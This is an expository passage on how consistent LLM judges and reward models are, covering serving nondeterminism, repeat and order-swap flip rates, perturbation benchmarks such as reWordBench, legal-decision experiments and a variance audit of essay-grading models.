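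The order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To keep all the chip's cores working, the software splits up the sums differently for small batches than for large ones. A judge's scores for an essay therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab shows that a common explanation, that the cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. The same large multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result each time.

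LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same cause. The remedy in both accounts is *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct outputs, but with batch-invariant software all 1,000 were identical.

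These shifts are tiny, so they change the next token only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. A judge that gives "A" a probability of 90% will return A whether the server is busy or quiet. But a near tie is more likely to occur somewhere in an explanation several hundred tokens long, and after the first changed token, everything that follows may differ.

Sometimes the model itself has changed. A provider may redirect an undated model name to a newer version, or change the hardware or software that runs the old one. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, checked whether customers of four providers could detect such changes. A dated name is safer because it fixes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But the infrastructure can still change and cause small differences in behaviour, according to one provider's documentation, which Zhu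 and Zhang cite.

Some providers also return a code, or fingerprint, that identifies the set-up behind each reply. Two of the four providers tested returned none. OpenAI's code took 19 values in one day of testing, and replies with the same code agreed no more often than replies with different codes (85% versus 88%). DeepSeek's code stayed constant, but 12% of repeated requests produced a different result. A model with new weights is arguably a different judge, but someone who sees only the model's name can't tell a change of judge from occasion noise.

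### Choosing between answers

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each on the same material at a temperature of 0.6. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 32B. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen.

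All three did worse on MT-Bench, where they chose between two chatbots' conversations or declared a tie. Their alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the comparisons.

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that switching off random sampling makes a judge consistent but somewhat less accurate. The evidence for lower accuracy is weak. On the summaries, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than each judge's accuracy typically varied between runs.

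An average can also hide large differences between questions. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at a temperature of 1. The flip rate here is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, so most questions were much more stable than the averages suggest. Eight questions had flip rates above 20% for each judge, while eight never flipped for GPT-4o-mini and ten never flipped for GPT-4.1-mini.

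Across all 29 questions, the chance that two calls disagree is probably around 20%. Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one verdict in seven would change if someone ran the comparison again, which is too low because either call could return the minority verdict. If 14% of a judge's verdicts on a question are in the minority, two calls will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

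Yagubyan's experiment was designed to be difficult, using pairs of good answers that the judges scored at more than 9 out of 10 on average. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips were probably reactions to order. At temperature 0, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan suspects that the provider's servers caused the remaining flips, but the shuffled order could explain them too.

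The same judges also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, whereas the average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If two answers are scored once each and get an 8 and a 9, the scores are therefore poor evidence that the second answer is better.

### Five hundred hard legal questions

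Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, so qualified people had already disagreed about each case. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They also had it change the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the training data of the models being tested.

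GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then decided who should win. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 0, reasoning step by step before each answer. Claude gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a question unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest, so these percentages are not flip rates. If a model favoured the same party 97% of the time on each question, about 46% of the questions would count as unstable. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to unanimous, but Claude's were not concentrated there. The strict definition still makes sense for litigation, where a party could lose on one call even if the other 19 would have gone the other way.

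A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had given the arguments different weight each time. In one free-speech case, the law allowed a restriction only if it went no further than necessary, and the models reached different conclusions about whether it did. Both outcomes may have been permissible, but two litigants with the same case would have received different results.

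The models overlapped only weakly in which questions they were unstable on. All three were unstable on 24 questions, more than the 11 or 12 or so expected if their instability had been unrelated, but the correlations between their stability scores were low, from 0.12 to 0.18. The fingerprint examiners' changes of mind, by contrast, clustered on certain difficult pairs. Reading a legal question may therefore not be enough to predict which models will be unstable on it.

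### Ranking candidates that are nearly tied

Zhu and Zhang originally wanted to know whether a model could judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They required the model to pass some reliability tests first, and they preregistered the pass marks, meaning they fixed them in writing before collecting the data. The model never passed, so they published an audit of the failure.

In the best-known test, Zhu and Zhang sent a judge 100 requests at temperature 0, each asking it to rank ten candidate solutions. At least 24 hours later, they sent the same requests again, byte for byte. All the replies were in the right format, and none of the recorded information about the model had changed. But only 78 of the 100 rankings were the same as before, below the pass mark of 99.

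The researchers at first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight, so they sent the same requests five times on each of two days. Rankings matched in 80.5% of cases within a day and 80.0% between days, so the overnight wait made no measurable difference. A repeat over five days gave 81.5% within a day and 81.0% between days. Typical same-day figures for the four providers ranged from 74% to 88%.

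A complete ranking of ten items is an extremely demanding thing to reproduce. It contains 45 pairs, and a single swap between neighbours makes the whole ranking count as changed. Zhu and Zhang scored the 100 original replays in three ways:

| What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The entire ranking | 78% |
| The first choice | 95% |
| The order of each pair | 98.6% |

If pairs had changed independently, 98.6% agreement would have left only about 52% of the rankings unchanged. More stayed the same because the changes were concentrated in a minority of rankings. Half of the 22 altered rankings differed by one swap between neighbours.

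The candidates were also hard to separate. The clearest measurements come from an earlier part of the project, in which a judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the measurement, the typical estimate moved by only 0.007, but in half the groups of four, the two closest estimates were no more than 0.0000000003 apart. The judge was therefore almost certain to reorder some candidates by chance, and the typical correlation between the first and second rankings was 0.40.

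This was largely due to the task. About 78% of the solutions were correct, and only 16% of the problems had a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. In the rest, all four candidates were correct or all four were wrong, so they had no true order. In Zhu and Zhang's simulations, even averaging 500 samples of each estimate never produced rankings stable enough to pass.

The ranking test was therefore close to a worst case, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge. They also concede that no judge of the kind they were testing could have reached their 99% pass mark, and that a trial run costing about three Chinese yuan would have shown this. Their result is better evidence about how consistently judges repeat fine distinctions than about ordinary judging, where one answer is often clearly better.

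They also tested whether running the judge on one's own computer solves the problem. They used a downloadable model with batch-invariant software. When the server handled one request at a time, 98.7% of repeated rankings matched. When eight other streams of requests ran alongside, the figure fell to 89.3%, slightly above the range for the commercial services. Disagreement had risen from 1.3% to 10.8%. (These figures leave out malformed rankings. Counting them as disagreements lowers the two match rates to 92.8% and 83.0%.)

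Batch-invariant software should have prevented this. The test covered one model, one type of chip and one version of the software, so the fault may lie in that set-up and not in the general method. The test does show that a heavy load can cause as much instability as customers of commercial services experience. Outsiders can't determine whether load is the actual cause in those services, because they can't observe the batches.

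### Why other tests give much higher figures

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues reported far better results for 17 judges. Each judge evaluated every item three to five times at temperature 0, with caching disabled. Alpha across the repeated runs averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, a harder collection in which one answer is objectively correct. The table gives some of the individual figures.

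| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 0.934 | 0.840 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.932 | 0.933 |

Temperature probably explains much of the difference from Haldar and Hockenmaier's results. Their Llama 3.1 had an alpha of 0.27 on MT-Bench at a temperature of 0.6, while Llama 3.3, a later model of the same size, had 0.954 at temperature 0. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different instructions and Haldar and Hockenmaier used fewer conversations. But Yagubyan's flip rates also fell sharply when the same two models were run at temperature 0.

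The form of the output explains most of the contrast with Zhu and Zhang. If a judge uses its labels about equally often, an alpha of 0.944 means two calls disagree roughly 3% or 4% of the time. Zhu and Zhang's judge changed its first choice in 5% of replays. On a simple choice, the two studies found similar amounts of noise, although one sounds reassuring and the other alarming. Written reasoning probably also adds noise, and Norman and colleagues suppressed the reasoning that several of their models normally produce, so their figures may not apply to those models in ordinary use.

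Reliability also depends on how difficult the cases are for the particular judge. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini were often wrong on JudgeBench, and both repeated their verdicts less reliably there than on MT-Bench. JudgeBench was much easier for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were at least as reliable on it as on MT-Bench. This fits the near-tie explanation, since a judge that can identify the correct answer will usually give one verdict a much higher probability than the other.

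The best recent models are both accurate and consistent, but a recent release date doesn't guarantee either quality. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that their newer judges were more consistent, but they tested only three. In the figures from Norman and colleagues, the eight judges released in 2026 have an average alpha of 0.930 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.956 for the nine older ones. On JudgeBench, both groups average 0.913.

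### Stable judges can still be wrong

A judge can have high test–retest reliability without judging well. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 17 judges on both collections, but its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was among the worst (a kappa of 0.289). In the legal experiment, Claude 3.5 was unstable on about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but it matched the courts' decisions no more often (52.9% versus 53.9%).

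Zhu and Zhang found a similar pattern when they planted arithmetic errors of known size. Over four runs, minutes apart, the judge's verdict changed on only 19 of 765 comparisons between a correct solution and a faulty one. But for one type of large error, it chose the correct solution only a third of the time, which is worse than chance.

Temperature 0 can also make close decisions look more secure than they are. Suppose that two almost identical essays have a 51% and a 49% chance of passing when the judge samples at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the first passes on every call and the second fails on every call, so the gap between their chances of passing grows from 2 percentage points to 100. Dwork and colleagues proposed a fairness condition that limits how much the chances of similar people may differ. By that condition, the judge is fairer at temperature 1, even though its verdicts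 vary between calls.

Repeated calls cannot expose a judge that always picks the first answer, because the input never changes. To detect this bias, an investigator has to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers.

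## Paired cases: changing what should not matter

In a paired test, the investigator changes one feature of a case that the grading standard treats as irrelevant, keeps everything else fixed, and counts how often the verdict changes. But a judge that contradicts itself on 5% of repeated calls will change about 5% of its verdicts even if the edit has no effect. The investigator therefore also sends the same version twice and subtracts the rate at which those two verdicts differ.

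Suppose that an essay has a probability p of passing and its edited version has a probability q. One call on each version gives different verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two calls on the same version differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the original and 2q(1 − q) for the edited one. Subtracting the average of these last two figures leaves a simple result:

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

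If the original passes 90% of the time and the edited version 60%, verdicts on the two versions differ 42% of the time, while two verdicts on the same version differ 33% of the time, averaged across the versions. Subtracting leaves 9%, although the edit cut the essay's chance of passing by 30 percentage points. For a noisy judge, it is better to grade each version many times and compare the pass rates. When a judge nearly always gives the same verdict on repeated calls, there is little noise to subtract, and the flip rate after the edit is a good measure of the edit's effect.

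### Swapping the order of two answers

Norman and colleagues gave 17 judges the same comparisons in both orders, at temperature 0. The flip rate here is the share of comparisons in which the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
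| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most reliable judge on repeated calls. Its verdicts differed only about 0.5% of the time on MT-Bench, so the order of the answers must account for almost all of its 18.9%. But Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts differed about 2% or 3% of the time on repeated calls, so ordinary noise may explain most of its 3.8%.

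The flip rates are better evidence of position bias than the departures from an even split that Norman and colleagues emphasise, such as Qwen's 19 percentage points. When a judge sees each pair in both orders, every consistent preference adds one win to each position. Without ties, Qwen's departure therefore couldn't exceed half its flip rate, or about 9.5 points. Ties probably explain the larger reported figure, since the first answer wins fewer than half the comparisons when a judge declares many ties, even if the judge has no position bias. An even split doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because a preference for the first answer on some questions can cancel out a preference for the second on others.

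Order-swap flip rates also track accuracy more closely than test–retest reliability does. Across the 17 judges, the published JudgeBench figures give a rank correlation of about 0.89 between a low flip rate and agreement with the correct answers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For test–retest reliability, the correlation is about 0.37. Part of the difference is built in, because only one answer in each JudgeBench pair is correct, so a judge that changes its choice when the order is swapped must be wrong at least once.

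### Six answers from one model

The best judges in that table had an easier task than many judges face in practice, since one of the two JudgeBench answers is objectively right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests finer distinctions with Sage, a suite of 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, choosing one answer or declaring a tie each time. A full run takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with a cheap model.

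Sage's order-swap measure is the share of answer pairs for which the judge's verdicts conflict when it sees the pair in both orders. If the judge picks answer A in one order, it must also pick A in the other. Picking A in one order and declaring a tie in the other counts as a conflict.

Feng and colleagues made two sets of answers to the same questions. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. This resembles a contest between chatbots. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which resembles choosing the best of several drafts by one model. Graduate-level readers averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard one.

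| Judge | Conflicts, easy set | Conflicts, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Two different people | 14.5% | 33.2% |

All thirteen models in the study did worse on the hard set. According to the paper's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini, and GPT-5-Chat's rate was much higher.

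Random variation between identical calls can't explain rates like these on its own. When Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each, at least 97% of the verdicts matched the usual one for that comparison, so two identical calls would disagree at most about 6% of the time. They don't break this figure down by judge or by difficulty, and nearly tied answers probably produce more noise. Even so, the order of the answers must cause most of the conflicts on the hard set. A slight preference for the first answer can decide the verdict when the two are almost equal, though not when one is clearly better.

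The figures for people are not comparable with those for the models. Feng and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students and gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so that nobody could remember an earlier choice. The 33.2% therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, whereas each model was compared with itself. It shows that people often disagree about these answers, as Feng and colleagues say, but not that a person is less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fair comparison would give the same student both orders some weeks apart.

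A judge could also get a perfect score on Sage by calling every pair a tie, or by always choosing the longer answer. The models evidently don't do this on a large scale. On the 599 questions with known correct preferences, the models with more order conflicts made more errors (rank correlation 0.89).

Changing the form of the question also makes judges inconsistent. Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer separately, twice, and checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the judge's direct comparison. On the hard set, it did in only 41.5% of GPT-5-Chat's comparisons and 32.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Tied scores probably account for many of the failures, since six answers by one model will often get the same mark.

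### Preferences that go in circles

A judge's preferences can form a cycle even when its verdict on each pair is consistent. Suppose it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever order it reads them in. No ranking fits these preferences. If a knockout contest starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. The winner depends on the schedule, which has nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

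Circles don't require any randomness. Imagine a judge that picks whichever answer is better on more of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each verdict is defensible on its own.

Sage measures this by counting the fewest verdicts, out of the 30 on each question, that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard set, the average was 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Order conflicts produce most of the total, although Feng and colleagues treat the measure as a separate test of whether a judge's preferences make sense as a whole. Every conflict forces at least one change, and Gemini had conflicts on a quarter of the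 15 pairs, or 3.75 per question, which leaves only 0.33 changes for anything else. For GPT-5-Chat, the remainder is 0.16.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gupta and Kumar looked directly for circles in the judgments of four judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of the checks found a violation, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one circle.

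Both results can be true because a handful of answers contains many groups of three. Six answers make 20 such groups. If each group had an independent 2% chance of forming a circle, about a third of the questions would contain at least one. The low rate matters more for comparing the average quality of two models, while the high rate matters more for reliably ranking the answers to a single question.

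Gupta and Kumar also found that reliability depended more on the criterion than on the choice of judge. Judges were most reliable when rating a summary's relevance, and least reliable when rating its fluency and its consistency with the article.

### Layout, paraphrases and typing errors

Other paired tests change the text of a case rather than the order of the answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that the research organisation RAND has published for this. One language model rewrites each case in several ways, another checks the results, and a person can accept, correct or reject them. Dev and colleagues define the judge as the model together with its rubric, so rewriting the rubric creates a new judge to test.

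They tried the software on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives average pass rates for school essays marked from 1 to 6 and for FORTRESS, a collection that tests whether models assist with threats to public safety.

| Change | Essays | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (duplicate) | 37.5% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 35.0–52.5% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 57.5% |
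| Longer version | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes, such as extra blank lines, generally harm judges more than paraphrasing does. The essay results don't support this, because hardly any edit lowered the pass rate below the already poor rate for unaltered duplicates. To pass, a judge had to give the expected score, whatever it had given the original. A judge that gave every version of an essay a 3 when the expected score was 4 would therefore fail each time, even though it was consistent.

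On FORTRESS, the 26-point drop for paraphrases looks more like a real effect. But each test used only ten cases per judge, so a judge that passes six out of ten could have a true pass rate from about 31% to 83%.

RAND's most useful addition is a set of edits that *should* change the verdict, because they expose a judge that gives every case the same label. In one of these tests, the software inserted rule violations into 16 records of AI agents at work. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11.

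*When Noise Fabricates Bias* used a much larger sample to study typing errors. It used questions that invite a stereotype. For example, two named employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A model had answered 3,822 such questions, and the judges decided whether each answer picked the first person, the second or neither. The study then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and asked the judges again.

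| Judge | Verdicts changed | From "neither" to a person | From a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

Nearly all of Llama's changes between "neither" and a person were towards a person. Typing errors alone would therefore raise the share of its answers that take a side from about 45% to 51%, and a researcher using Llama to measure stereotyping would find more of it in badly typed text. The study suggests that recognising a neutral answer requires understanding the whole passage, while a surviving fragment can be enough to suggest a choice. The 3,822 items come from only 42 questions with different names filled in, but the imbalance appeared in 41 of the 42 when the study combined several kinds of noise.

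Informal language also affected Llama's verdicts. Social-media slang changed 10.6% of them, and sentence endings from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah" and "yaar", changed 12.0%.

GPT-5.4's flip rate stayed close to 2% for every kind of noise, with similar numbers of changes in each direction. This could be ordinary variation between calls rather than a reaction to the noise. The study collected only one verdict from each judge on the clean text, so it has no measure of that variation. This matters little for the other three judges, which ran locally and always chose the most probable token.

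### Reward models: the same number every time

To learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, a reward model gives the two answers in each pair the scores r₁ and r₂. A standard formula turns the difference into a predicted probability that people prefer the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

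A trained reward model that scores each answer separately automatically passes tests for repeatability, answer order and circular preferences. It doesn't choose any words at random, so the same text always gets the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. The order of two answers can't matter, because the model reads each one separately. And because it ranks answers by their scores, it can't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

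A model that scores answers the same way on every call can still treat like cases differently, because it may have learned to score the wrong features. If the people who labeled its training data often chose longer answers, the score may rise with length, even when the extra words add nothing. Two answers with the same content then get different scores every time.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 28 kinds of edit and ten leading models. Seven of the models gave numerical scores, and three were language models trained to compare two answers. The cases came from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks that answer higher. The table gives results for one of the seven scoring models, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Skywork.

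| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 91% | 92% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths problems | 95% | 73% |
| "Bad" after each line of good code, "good" after each line of bad code | 93% | 22% |
| "Bad" after each line of both programs | 93% | 93% |

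The maths problems in RewardBench are flawed because the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, most of the models became less accurate, so they had probably been relying partly on the box. One InternLM model was unaffected.

The misleading comments in the code are more of an attack than a natural variation, and a result far below 50% means that the model usually followed them. Paraphrases are a fairer test, and they typically lower the ten models' accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points. Because an edit can correct some rankings while spoiling others, the share of changed rankings is at least as large as the drop in accuracy and can be much larger.

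The edits also changed the models' ranking. Of the seven that give numerical scores, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits. Someone choosing a reward model by its RewardBench result could easily have chosen a different one if the same answers had been worded or formatted slightly differently.

### Training a model to ignore paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in training. They had a language model paraphrase each answer y as y′, and trained a reward model to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the data:

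(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

Here s is the score that people gave the answer. The first term penalises wrong scores, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The constant α, which they set to 10, weights the second term.

| Type of case | Ordinary training: before and after edits | Paraphrase training: before and after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
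| Difficult conversation | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The new model lost less accuracy when Wu and colleagues edited the text. Paraphrases were the only edits in its training data, but it also handled other changes better, such as misleading instructions. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, each with the original's score, helped less.

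The new model was less accurate on the original text in all four categories. In three of them, it was more accurate once the text had been edited, so it is probably the better choice for varied, real-world text. On safety cases it was less accurate both before and after editing, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of safety examples in their training data. A very large α would eventually produce a model that is perfectly consistent but useless, because it would give every answer the same score.

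They also used both reward models to pick the best of 64 drafts. An LLM judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The gain is modest, and the consistency of LLM judges is itself in doubt.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced Crome, a method that teaches a reward model both what to notice in an answer and what to ignore. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in just one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model learns not to reward differences in style or length for their own sake.

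Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and was more robust than the alternatives on reWordBench. It doesn't need a list of irrelevant features, which would be endless, but it depends on a language model to decide which features are relevant. A mistake in that decision would become part of the reward model's standard.

### Has the edit changed the merits?

Critics of a paired test can always object that the edit changed the merits, and sometimes they are right. One of reWordBench's edits converts text to speech and back. In the example Wu and colleagues print, this changes "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark", which is a worse answer to a request for two sea animals. Safety training can also interfere with the editing. RAND's editing model tended to avoid inserting rule violations into the agents' records, and people had to correct 14 of the 16.

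The objection is weak for letters that look identical to any reader, but stronger for paraphrases and typing errors. Wu and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand only on a small scale, and in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, nobody checked whether the noisy passages kept their meaning.

Investigators can limit the problem by making the same edit to both answers in a pair. Putting quotation marks around an answer may make it slightly worse, but if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher. For this reason, Wu and colleagues mostly judge their models by rankings. The method works less well for random damage, which may alter the crucial word in one answer but not in the other.

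The four judges of stereotyping evaluated the same passages containing typing errors, and Gemma changed 1.2% of its verdicts while Llama changed 10.7%. If the typing errors had changed the meaning of many passages, Gemma should have changed more of its verdicts. Most of Llama's changes are therefore probably mistakes, although Gemma might in principle be too insensitive to detect a real difference.

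### Sympathy and precedent

People may agree on what an edit to a legal case changed and still disagree about whether it should matter. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) summarises an experiment based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Posner and Saran took the design from Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who had used it with 31 US federal judges and with law students. Participants decide an appeal that comes in four versions. The defendant is either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it.

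This design includes a change that should affect the verdict as well as one that should not. In *Judge AI*, sympathy influenced only the judges, while precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and the students but not the judges. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by changing its instructions, but failed.

The evidence about the model is probably firmer than the evidence about the judges. GPT-4o can decide all four versions with no memory of the others, which a person can't do. If each judge decided only one, there were about eight judges per version. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in 2026, describes the effect of sympathy on the judges as "at the margins". In another experiment, about which state's or country's law should govern a dispute, AI models applied the rules without a mistake,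 while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors.

These results don't show that language models are consistent on legal questions in general, because a model can follow a clear precedent every time and still give inconsistent answers when the law is unclear. GPT-4o often contradicted itself in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment on appeals that had divided real judges.

The experiment can't settle whether GPT-4o was right to ignore sympathy, because that is a question about the law. Posner has doubts about strict rule-following, and asked his lecture audience whether they would want law students as judges. If a good judge should take some account of who the defendant is, then the two defendants were not alike, and GPT-4o was wrong to treat them alike.

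## Crossed panels: many judges scoring the same cases

To find out whether a student would have got a better mark from a different judge, an investigator has to test more than one. In a *crossed design*, every judge scores every case, ideally several times. The federal judges of 1974 formed a crossed panel, but each judged each case only once. Repeated scoring is cheap with language models. One audit of 12 judges and 2,377 essays cost about $460.

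### Splitting the variation into parts

Suppose that several judges mark the same essays, three times each. An investigator can write every mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + essay + judge + (judge × essay) + repetition

The essay term is how far an essay's average mark over all judges and calls is from the overall average. The judge term is the judge's severity, and its variance is the square of level noise. The judge × essay term is what remains of a judge's average mark for an essay after subtracting the overall average and the first two terms, and its variance is the square of stable pattern noise. The repetition term is the difference between a single call's mark and that judge's average for that essay, which is occasion noise.

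The spread of each judge's three marks for the same essay gives the repetition variance, and the differences between the judges' averages over all the essays give the judge variance. To estimate the judge × essay variance, the investigator has to subtract a third of the repetition variance, because that much remains in the average of a judge's three marks and makes the judges' tastes look more different than they are. If each judge marks each essay only once, the judge × essay variance can't be separated from the repetition variance.

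*Generalizability theory* is the statistical method behind this calculation. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and it became a standard tool in educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on language models, explains that the method estimates how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others the investigator considers equally acceptable. The investigator therefore has to decide which judges, wordings and calls count as acceptable before calculating anything.

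Caching can invalidate the repetition estimate. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned a stored reply, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most complete audit of this kind is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), whose main analyses were preregistered. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people scored each essay. Each model marked each essay at least three times, at a temperature of 0.7.

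The table groups the published variances for the Brazilian essays by type of noise. The standard deviations are in points on the 1,000-point scale.

| Source | Type of noise | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay and essay question | None | 121 | 60.2% |
| Judge | Level | 64 | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay or question | Stable pattern | 61 | 15.4% |
| Repetition | Occasion | 43 | 7.8% |

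About two-fifths of the variance is therefore noise. If two judges picked at random each marked the same essay once, the difference between their marks would have a standard deviation of about 139 points. Level noise and pattern noise are nearly equal, as they were in the 1981 survey of federal judges. Occasion noise is the smallest part, and much of it came from the temperature setting. Random sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated calls, depending on the judge. Severity hardly depended on temperature. No judge's average moved by more than 9 points when Sunkavalli lowered the temperature to 0.

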